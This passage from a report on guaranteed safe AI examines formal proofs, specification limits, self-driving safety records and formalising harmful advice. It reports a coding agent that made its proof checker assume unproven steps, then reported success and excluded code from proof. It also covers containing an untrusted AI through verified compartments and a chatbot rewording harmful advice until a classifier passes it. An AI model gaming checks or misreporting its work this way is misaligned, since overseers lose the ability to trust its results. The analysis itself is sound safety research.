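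In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he said Anthropic models had produced. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. That is about 36 times as long as the seL4 proof. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, some with Lean certificates, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A gatekeeper would likewise accept proofs that no person had followed.

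### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

In these mathematical cases, people had settled what to prove long before any AI system started work on a proof. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published their conjecture in 2009, and it can be stated in one sentence. Once Lean has verified a proof of that sentence, little remains to dispute.

The correctness of software can rarely be defined in one sentence. Fisher and colleagues compare seL4, a verified microkernel, with CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does, and that is nearly the whole specification. No short statement defines a correct microkernel. The researchers suggest this is one reason the CompCert project took three person-years while the seL4 proof alone took 11.

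Faster proofs make this difference more important. Suppose a project needs one year for its specification and 11 for its proof. If AI makes the proof 40 times faster, the whole project shrinks from 12 years to about 15 months, but the specification's share of the work rises from 8 per cent to 78 per cent. Even faster proofs could then save only about three more months. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one engineer's account of designing a verified chip with AI agents, makes the related point that AI has made candidate proofs easy to produce, but establishing that they can be trusted can still take a lot of work.

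Philipp's project shows how a program can pass its proofs and still be wrong. SSH is a standard way for two computers to set up an encrypted connection. Both sides calculate the same keys from several shared values, which they must combine in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed, because the proofs covered crashes and memory errors and nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange between the two computers also succeeded. The error appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which couldn't read it.

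In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a step that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs again went through, but official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Philipp could check the code against published test values and other people's programs because these standards are public and widely used. A company that wants its agent to handle customers' complaints safely has no second implementation of safe conduct to compare the agent with.

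Agents may also get around a proof checker by changing what has to be proved, so a proof is only reliable if someone controls what the agent can assume or leave out. Dalrymple told ARIA that an AI system would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, since a proof must cover every case. That is right about the checker itself. But when Philipp's agent couldn't prove certain steps, it inserted a command that made the checker assume them, and then reported success. Philipp prohibited using the command for that purpose. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof, which he couldn't ban outright because it is sometimes necessary.

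The theorem about xv6 needs the same care, although its specification is unusually concrete. It describes what may appear on the screen after a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", the screen may show only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. A computer that never displayed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system and confirmed that it responds. They also found a bug in the official mathematical model of the processor, which would be part of the world model in GS AI terms. If a widely used model of a man-made chip contained an error, a model of a hospital or a market probably would too.

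AI can also help to write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) presents a tool that drafts them for existing programs and helps to verify the result. On average, this takes 28 minutes and costs 62 US cents per program, whereas one earlier project took five months of manual work to specify and verify a program that reads security certificates. This weakens the claim that specifications will stay expensive. But a specification drawn from a program's code may reproduce the code's mistakes, just as a translation from C to Rust can. Someone who knows what the program is for therefore still has to read the specification and judge whether it is right.

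Bounded interfaces are attractive because their rules can be short and easy to check. The rule that an agent pays only listed suppliers fits on one line, and an accountant can check it. A rule that depends on a definition of a fair answer or a helpful diagnosis takes a document that few people can review, and making proofs easier to produce does not make that document easier to review.

### Whether this counts as AI safety

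One commenter on Ammann's essay welcomed better software security but objected that "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Verified firewalls and kernels would be useful even if AI had never been invented. They don't make an AI system honest or give it better aims, and a company could run a dangerous model on perfectly verified software. The objection is correct but limited, and another commenter conceded that security is not a direct safety agenda.

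The reply is that it limits what a misbehaving system can damage. That commenter argued that it would help with AI control, the effort to use powerful systems safely without trusting them. HACMS provides better evidence than anything in the discussion because one of its experiments started with the attacker already inside.

In the second phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two sealed compartments, one for the verified software that communicated with the ground and one for an ordinary Linux system with an unverified camera program. The researchers gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, so they could install and run any software there. After six weeks, the attackers had not found a way out of it. In one test they attacked while the quadcopter was flying, and the attack destroyed the camera program but did not affect the flight controls.

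In the third phase the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave its zone. An AI system acting against its operators would be in much the same position as that camera. The proof about the compartments doesn't depend on what runs inside them, so a language model could replace the Linux system without itself being verified.

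This answer is strong for harm that has to cross the compartment's wall, but much weaker when the verified part relies on data from the untrusted part. The attackers couldn't disrupt the flight because the flight controls didn't need the camera. If the quadcopter had used the camera to avoid power lines, the attackers could have sent a picture of clear sky through a channel that the designers had left open on purpose. A self-driving car depends on its cameras in this way, so verified compartments can protect its brakes from hackers but can't stop it from missing a pedestrian.

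Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem gives a precise statement of the same limit. On xv6, a user can run an unknown program in a sandbox, a restricted mode that cuts it off from most of the computer. The theorem guarantees that the program can't damage the kernel or alter any file it wasn't given access to when it started, and that the computer will behave correctly again after a restart. Until the restart, though, the program may display anything on the screen. That leaves little to worry about if the program works by changing files, but a chatbot does all of its work on the screen, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can tell the user.

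## How far the methods hold on real roads

Advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI both use driving as a reference case, so it matters how well the methods work for cars. The RSS proofs are correct about their models, but the numbers they depend on are hard to know on a real road. Proofs also seem to have contributed little to the safety of the driverless cars with the best public safety record.

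### Slopes, bends and unknown brakes

The following-distance formula needs one figure for how hard each car can brake. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that many of the factors that determine this figure change from one stretch of road to the next.

Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, so a car that can brake at 4 m/s² on level ground manages only about 3 m/s² on a 10 per cent downhill grade. That is the same loss as on the wet road in the earlier example, and it lengthens the minimum gap by the same amount if the front car has already reached level ground. On ice, tyres may have less than a tenth of the grip the formula's user hopes for, and the rear car might not be able to slow down on that hill.

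Bends also limit how hard a car can brake, because its tyres use the same grip to turn and to slow down. Driving at 20 m/s around a bend of 100 m radius takes 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, 3 m/s² is left for braking, because the two accelerations are at right angles.

The braking ability of the car in front is even harder to know. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg also makes a difference. Some tyres grip so well that there is no convenient physical limit on how hard the car can brake. The rear car's brakes may be worn, overheated or wet from a puddle. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car can brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to the side, slides on ice.

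Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. About 40 m is enough if both cars have good grip, but the gap has to be almost 700 m if only the rear car is on ice. Engineers could make the proof cover both cases by always using the larger figure, but drivers wouldn't accept a car that left a 700 m gap on a dry road.

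They also found that the original formula allows some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car in the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The rear car would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating during its response time, and it hits the front car unless it started at least 2.4 m behind. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder, which could easily be false behind an overloaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues therefore added a term to the formula.

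### Smaller domains

The paper is partly a reply from the RSS side, since Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and paid for the research. It proposes dividing the operational design domain into many "micro" domains, each with narrow limits on grip, slope and speed. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe gap for each domain separately, and software in the car uses sensors, maps and weather reports to choose the domain that applies. The software can also switch domains early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

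Each proof then holds with certainty within its domain, and the only uncertainty is whether the software has chosen the right domain. Testers can try out the worst case of each small domain on a track, so the division is useful even if it only moves the uncertainty, an objection Koopman and colleagues anticipate. But the car has to estimate the road's grip before it needs to brake, and the paper leaves the mathematics of switching between domains to future work. If the software chooses the wrong domain on one trip in 10,000, the car will probably still arrive safely on that trip, but the proof won't guarantee it.

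A later standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as how hard they may brake, but it does not specify the values either.

One of the paper's examples is a street lined with parked cars. A child might run out from behind any of them, but if automated cars always expected this, traffic would come to a standstill. Koopman and colleagues want the car to become more cautious when children are about, and to slow right down if a ball rolls into the road. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, it was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The formula has no term for how much caution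 those surroundings called for, which is what matters in this case, rather than following distance.

### What the crash records show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage. The most useful study of its safety was done outside the company, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. It compares these cars with everyone else driving in the same four urban areas, excluding freeways. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Waymo cars covered about 50 million miles and the human drivers about 222 billion.

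Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. The gap ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The last figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain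 Shift* (2026), it found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries.

These studies share some weaknesses. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains only part of the difference, since crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags go off in empty cars too. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't by itself make a car safe. The studies' results are also not evidence about other companies.

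Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all American operators. For every 100 fairly serious crashes in which a driverless car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which a driverless car hit the vehicle in front. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car may have been the main contributor to just 10 of the 64 crashes.

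This is roughly what one would expect from cars that obeyed the RSS rules, which guarantee only that a car won't cause a collision. Judgments about blame need some caution, though, because the operators write the crash reports. When Jang had a language model read these reports, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

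The pattern is also no evidence that a proof made the cars safe. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is ready. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo's public account of this process doesn't mention formal proof. Koopman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet was using RSS, but the fleet's mileage isn't published, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate.

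### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car fails at random, on average r times per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

This is the source of the earlier figure of three failures per million miles. A claim of one per million would be too strong, because a car with exactly that failure rate would drive a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

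The American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Under the rule, a company would need about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than 1.3. One death would raise the requirement to about 365 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 230 million miles without a death.

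Waymo has now driven further than that, but says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Serious injuries are more common, so the data support a much stronger conclusion about them. With three serious-injury crashes on record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is about eight, far below the 58 for human drivers.

The rule also strengthens Mobileye's argument for proofs. The 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite is the distance in which a car a thousand times safer than a human driver would have one fatal accident on average. Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

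All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few for a firm conclusion. This is reasonable for measuring the benefit so far, but a new version can behave in ways that were not tested in the earlier miles.

### School buses and closed lanes

In August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intended to do. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars did stop, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had programmed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had not caused this problem before, but with the new predictions the software sometimes calculated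 that the stopped car was blocking the bus. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and changed their software to prioritize staying stopped. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after it.

A car can pass a stopped bus without breaking any distance rule, so a proof that it keeps its distance would not have exposed this behaviour. A rulebook with ranked rules, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, comes closer to exposing it, and Waymo's fix in effect changed the ranking. But the ranking helps only if the software interprets the scene correctly.

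Roadworks caused more persistent trouble. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in late June.

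Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt, but California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final fix. It issued a second recall on the same day as the first, for cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

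Some failures had causes other than perception. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy of keeping the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk.

None of this contradicts the low crash rates, which exclude freeways and count only crashes, so they miss a car that drives through a building site without hitting anyone. But the recalls show that much of good driving lies outside the rules that researchers have proved. In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo first responded by shrinking the operational design domain until the problem could no longer arise.

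### When one network does the driving

Engineers could trace the school bus error to a change in prediction and a badly ranked priority because those were identifiable parts of the software. An end-to-end driving model instead uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. EMMA, a research model of this kind that Waymo presented in 2024, builds on Google's Gemini language model and writes the planned path as text. Other vision-language models also describe the scene or give reasons for a manoeuvre. This may help engineers find mistakes, but a plausible reason does not prove that the network chose the path because of it.

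Such models give engineers fewer places to check. A requirement that the detector report any stationary object from 60 m away is of little use if there is no separate detector. Repairs are also harder to contain. Engineers can't simply move one rule above another. If they retrain the network with more examples of school buses, its behaviour in other situations may change too, so they have to repeat the other tests.

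The distance rules still apply well after this change because RSS never depended on how the planner works. A checker can still compare the path's positions and speeds with the RSS limits, but it needs its own measurements, for instance from radar, because distances from the driving network would contain that network's mistakes.

To enforce rules about flashing lights, cones and hand signals, the checker has to recognise these things itself, which probably takes another neural network. The physical task stays the same size as the learned part grows, but this only helps with rules that engineers can state in physical terms.

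### Where the confidence comes from

Driving is therefore a weaker precedent for proof than advocates such as Manheim suggest. Proofs have established what distance is safe under stated conditions and have let people argue about those conditions precisely. But most of the public evidence that driverless taxis are safe comes from the miles they have driven. That evidence is convincing for crashes that happen often enough to measure, but still inconclusive for deaths.

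Waymo's miles are informative because the cars kept to mapped city streets in places with little snow, so researchers could compare them with people driving on the same kinds of road. We can learn little from them about freeway driving, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed.

Dickson was right that no company sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. But experience with self-driving cars is also evidence against the claim that only a proof can give enough assurance, at least where failures are small, visible and frequent enough to learn from. A company that runs a general-purpose AI system can collect records of use much faster than Waymo collects miles, and for everyday errors those records may serve just as well. They would help far less with a catastrophe that must not happen even once, or with attackers who search for cases missing from the records. A self-driving car company can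 also withdraw from freeways if something goes wrong there, but a company that sells its model for every purpose can't restrict its use in the same way unless it first decides, as Khlaaf recommends, which uses to support.

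## Whether safe conduct can be written as a formal specification

The most basic disagreement between advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI is whether anyone can formally specify safe conduct. Researchers have done this for much of driving, but found that even a familiar phrase like "cutting in" has several meanings. The same problem is much worse for systems that give advice.

### Hazardous driving in English and in logic

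ISO 34502 is an international standard for assessing the safety of automated driving, based on work by Japanese carmakers. It describes in English the hazardous scenarios that an automated car should be able to handle. The National Institute of Informatics' *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that people may interpret the phrase "forcible lane change" differently.

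Mitsubishi Electric suggested ISO 34502 to the ERATO MMSD project as a test case. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) translates 24 of the standard's motorway scenarios into signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. The scenarios combine three types of road section, two actions by the automated car (keeping its lane or changing it) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating).

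In English, scenario 1 is that the automated car keeps its lane on a main roadway while another vehicle cuts in dangerously. In logic, with simplified names, it becomes:

scenario 1 = safeStart ∧ mainRoad ∧ (keepsLane U danger) ∧ cutIn

cutIn = ¬sameLane ∧ F(danger ∧ F[0,d](sameLane ∧ ahead))

danger = G[0,d] tooClose

safeStart = G[0,s] ¬tooClose

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", and U means "until". G[0,d] means "at every moment of the next d seconds", F means "at some moment from now on", and F[0,d] means "at some moment in the next d seconds". A cut-in therefore happens if the other vehicle starts outside the car's lane, danger arises later, and within the next d seconds the vehicle is in the lane and ahead of the car.

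The team's early definition of "danger" was too loose. When they tried it in STL Debugger, a tool that generates example traffic satisfying a formula, it produced two vehicles too far apart to affect each other. The team then defined danger as a gap shorter than the RSS distance, both along the road and across it. They chose the braking values to match a German rule of thumb that sets the safe gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 m and their formula gives about 48 m.

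The formulas also had to include the condition that the scenario starts safely, which a human reader would take for granted. The formula "keepsLane U danger" is immediately true if the danger is already present, so recordings that began with the vehicles too close together trivially satisfied most of the early formulas.

"Decelerate" and "ahead" were ambiguous too. The standard explains deceleration as a difference in speed, so a vehicle that brakes hard but is still faster than the car behind it doesn't count as decelerating. "Ahead" may mean that the whole vehicle is in front, or only its nose. Reimann and colleagues compared strict and relaxed readings on drone recordings of German motorways, using 32,398 cases in which two cars came too close after a safe start. The formulas matched 74.2 per cent of the cases with the strict readings. Counting actual braking and acceleration raised this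 to 93.5 per cent, and relaxing the position rules raised it to 96.1 per cent.

These percentages depend on the team's own definition of danger. They show that the scenarios cover nearly every way in which the gap became too short, but not that a driver would have felt endangered each time. In the same recordings, one earlier team had counted 1,017 cut-ins, and another had counted 144 or 7,219, depending on how it measured danger. Reimann and colleagues found 4,091 with their strict reading and 9,364 with the relaxed one. Engineers could agree that a car must cope with cut-ins and still mean sets of situations that differ in size by up to a factor of 65.

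The translation into logic still required judgment, but it made each judgment explicit, so other people can dispute it. Hasuo compares such requirements to contracts between information systems and society. The task was manageable partly because the formulas describe only the hazards. The car's required response is much shorter to state. It must avoid a collision, or make it less severe if it is unavoidable.

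### The specification scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state |
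| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI has put together from parts, all of which people have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties that are hard to state |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context |

The RSS following distance is at level 3, since it covers one property and uses only measurable quantities. A formal version of the whole traffic code, with all its exceptions, would be at level 6. Rules about school buses and hand signals are probably at level 4 for now, because they depend on a neural network.

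A coding agent's permissions also fit level 3. Its owner can restrict it to changing files in one folder and contacting servers on a list, and can forbid it from deleting backups. Operating systems already define files and folders exactly, so nobody needs to debate the terms. The permissions don't cover whether the agent's code does what the owner wanted, which is harder to specify.

A chatbot's duty not to give harmful advice is usually specified at level 2, where developers write principles in ordinary language and a model interprets them. Developers could move the duty to level 4 by writing "no answer is harmful" in logic and training a neural network to classify answers as harmful or not, but the logic would add almost nothing because all the difficulty is in the classification. Level 4 is more useful when the learned terms are narrow. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications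 of this mixed kind for AI agents, with some terms left in natural language.

### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of how hard specifications become in open-ended settings. A first attempt at a formula might compare two probabilities:

P(harm to the listener, given the answer) − P(harm to the listener, given no answer) ≤ ε

Here ε is the extra risk society is willing to accept. Suppose someone with back pain asks what to take, and the chatbot suggests ibuprofen.

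Whether a chatbot's suggestion to take ibuprofen is harmful depends on the listener. Most adults can take ibuprofen safely for a few days, but it can be dangerous for someone who has kidney disease or takes blood thinners. Suppose one user in 200 has such a condition. Even if the drug harmed all of them, the average extra risk would be 0.5 per cent, so the chatbot would meet a limit of 1 per cent on average while seriously harming some people. If the limit has to hold for every listener, the chatbot can't suggest ibuprofen without knowing the person's medical history, and people may leave things out.

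The formula also relies on a particular view of causation, because it compares the answer with no answer. If the user would have taken ibuprofen anyway, the two probabilities are equal and the advice counts as harmless, even though a pharmacist would have warned them. The formula could instead compare the answer with what a good doctor would have said. But then the chatbot counts as doing harm whenever its answer is worse than the doctor's, even if it leaves the user better off than before. Formal theories of causation can make either comparison precise, but someone still has to choose one.

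Someone must also decide which borderline cases count as harm. Ibuprofen may relieve pain but upset the stomach, and advice to leave a secure job may make a person miserable for a year but glad after five. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague concept and note that people disagree about some cases. Engineers can settle many borderline cases in driving by choosing a number, such as a limit on how hard a lane change may force another driver to brake, but there is no agreed scale for comparing harms as different as an upset stomach and a lost job.

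Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a weaker rule, under which the chatbot must never give advice it believes is harmful. This rule needs a less detailed world model, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Even then, a chatbot with false beliefs could follow the rule and still give dangerous advice.

### Measures that fail as targets

Developers can use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the verdict of a classifier trained on examples of harmful answers. But by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A classifier that wrongly accepts one harmful answer in 1,000 may be good enough if the chatbot writes its answers without regard to the classifier. Suppose instead that users like a certain piece of harmful advice, and the chatbot keeps rewording it until the classifier accepts it. If each attempt has an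 independent chance of one in 1,000, the chatbot has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Training a model to satisfy the classifier can have a similar effect.

The RSS distance is also a proxy for safety, but it remains reliable when a planner optimises against it. A planner rewarded for speed will close to the minimum gap, and the proof covers that gap as well as any longer one. Under the proof's assumptions, keeping the distance is sufficient to avoid hitting the car in front, whereas a classifier's approval is only correlated with harmlessness. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest looking for conservative conditions that are sufficient for safety, even if they rule out some safe behaviour. For advice, the only obvious such condition is to say nothing, and even silence can be harmful if someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack.

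Developers could also learn the specification from people's choices. However, most sources of data fit several different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or may be afraid of lifts. The learned specification is also usually another neural network that nobody can read.

### Forbidding outcomes and avoiding regions

The advocates' best reply is that many useful specifications don't need to define harm, because they forbid a few outcomes that are easy to state. Besides secure logins and DNA synthesis machines that can't make listed sequences, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Location and time are easy to define, although the chip still needs a trustworthy way to measure them. Rules like these don't cover most of what a chatbot could do wrong,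 but they can prevent some of the worst uses of AI.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this idea. It proposes specifying which states of the world the system must avoid, without trying to describe everything people want. The system would then have to reach a goal while avoiding those states, as in goal-aware RSS.

For a coding agent, the forbidden region could include every state from which the company can no longer restore last night's backup. Nobody would have to define good code or a harmful change, since the company could undo any damage to its files and lose only a day's work. This approach is strong for files and cars, but weaker for secrets, which a company can't take back once an agent has sent them to a stranger, and for conversation, because nobody can return a person to the state they were in before reading the answer.

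### Using AI to find the gaps

Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to improve draft specifications by finding counterexamples, surprising consequences and cases where two drafts differ. STL Debugger did something similar for the driving scenarios. Several studies in 2026 measured how well AI can turn what people want into formal statements and detect mistakes in those statements.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Only the user knows which, so Lahiri regards checking specifications as the main bottleneck. He recommends testing whether a specification is sound, meaning that it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning that it rejects incorrect behaviour. In one case, expert reviewers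 had rated as "strong" a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, but an automated completeness test showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

Asking people about concrete cases seems to work well. Lahiri describes a study in which 15 professional developers used a tool that showed them example inputs and outputs to approve or reject. They judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without the tool. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies the same idea to formal rules. The paper's tool finds a case where two plausible translations of a sentence give different results and asks the user which result they intended. On one set of tasks, using a fairly small model, the tool raised the share of returned translations that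 were correct from 75 to 91.6 per cent. A program that knew the right answers simulated the users, so real users would probably do somewhat worse.

Models do much worse when they see faulty code along with the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with an English description of what it should do. Each model wrote a correct specification, which would have exposed the fault, for only about a quarter of the programs. In about 7 per cent of all attempts, the faulty program passed verification, more often because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification than because the specification was too weak. The models were not the newest, and the automatic check could not classify many of the more complex specifications, so the true success rate may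 be higher. Even so, a company shouldn't let an agent derive its safety rules from its own code.

Newer models translate precise statements much better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from mathematics textbooks into the language of the proof checker Lean. An agent based on the older model GPT-5.2 produced well-formed statements in 87.2 per cent of cases, but only 57.7 per cent also passed a check of their meaning by two AI judges. The agent mistranslated one theorem about sets of invertible matrices. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translated theorem also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, for which it is false.

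A judge accepted 83 per cent of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other AI models reviewed the 54 well-formed statements that the judge had rejected and found only 4 real translation errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't review the accepted translations, so the full error rate is unknown. But translation may soon stop being the main difficulty for statements that already have an exact meaning.

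Methods for checking that a specification matches its requirement have improved as well. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one case this exposed a specification that was meant to remove the first element of a list but removed the last. Averaged over correct and incorrect specifications, the method gave the right verdict 88 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both the requirement and the specification was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time. An error rate of about one in ten is acceptable for a tool that helps human reviewers decide where to look, but far too high for the only check on something dangerous.

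A translator can also hide a mistake in the original text by correcting it. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for "silent correction", in which a model translates a flawed step of reasoning as if it were correct. General-purpose models did this much less often than models trained specially for translation. If a safety rule contains a mistake, its author needs to know, because the model's correction may not match what the author meant.

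In all these studies, the requirement has a definite meaning, at least once the user has answered a question or two, such as whether to remove both 2s. But society hasn't decided how to weigh a year of misery against a better career. AI could produce thousands of borderline cases for people to judge, which would make the disagreements clearer without resolving them.

### What success would mean for an open-ended assistant

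Ammann also points out, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that most other safety methods face the same gap between what people intend and what they specify. One of her examples is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. She argues that it is unclear how those principles affect the model's behaviour, whereas anyone can inspect a formal specification. This is true but is the weakest of the replies, because it doesn't make the gap smaller. A person reading a chatbot's answers may also object to one that no rule covers, while a gatekeeper lets through everything its specification allows.

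A specification for an open-ended assistant doesn't have to reach level 7 to be useful. Some professions, such as fact-checking, regulate open-ended work through procedures. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and finds no formal specification for two of fact-checkers' routine tasks, putting a claim into checkable form and correcting a published verdict. But four of the five commitments in the profession's code of principles govern how fact-checkers work, not what they conclude. For instance, fact-checkers must describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check.

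An assistant could follow similar rules. In the ibuprofen example, a rule could require it to ask about kidney disease and other medicines before recommending a drug. Written in logic, the rule is "no recommendation until the user has answered", with an exception for conversations in which no drug comes up. The rule would be at level 4 because a neural network would still have to recognise a recommendation, but this is a much narrower task than judging whether an answer is harmful. The rule wouldn't prevent all bad advice, just as keeping a safe distance doesn't prevent all bad driving.

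One test of such rules is whether several teams working separately from the same English text write formal versions that agree on nearly all of a large set of conversations. The counts of cut-ins show how much those versions could disagree. Their verdicts should also match those of people who didn't write the rules, on both good and bad conversations, which is Lahiri's test of soundness and completeness. Goodhart's law is a reason to check that the verdicts still match after developers have trained a model to satisfy the rules.

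Suppose people judge 300 new conversations to be bad and the specification rejects every one. By the same calculation as for miles without a crash, the specification misses at most 1 per cent of bad conversations, with 95 per cent confidence. Even a perfect proof that the assistant follows the specification would not give a stronger guarantee against bad advice than this measured error rate. The figure would also hold only for conversations like the 300 tested, and people looking for a way around the rules would try different ones.

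## Whether surroundings that include people can be modelled soundly

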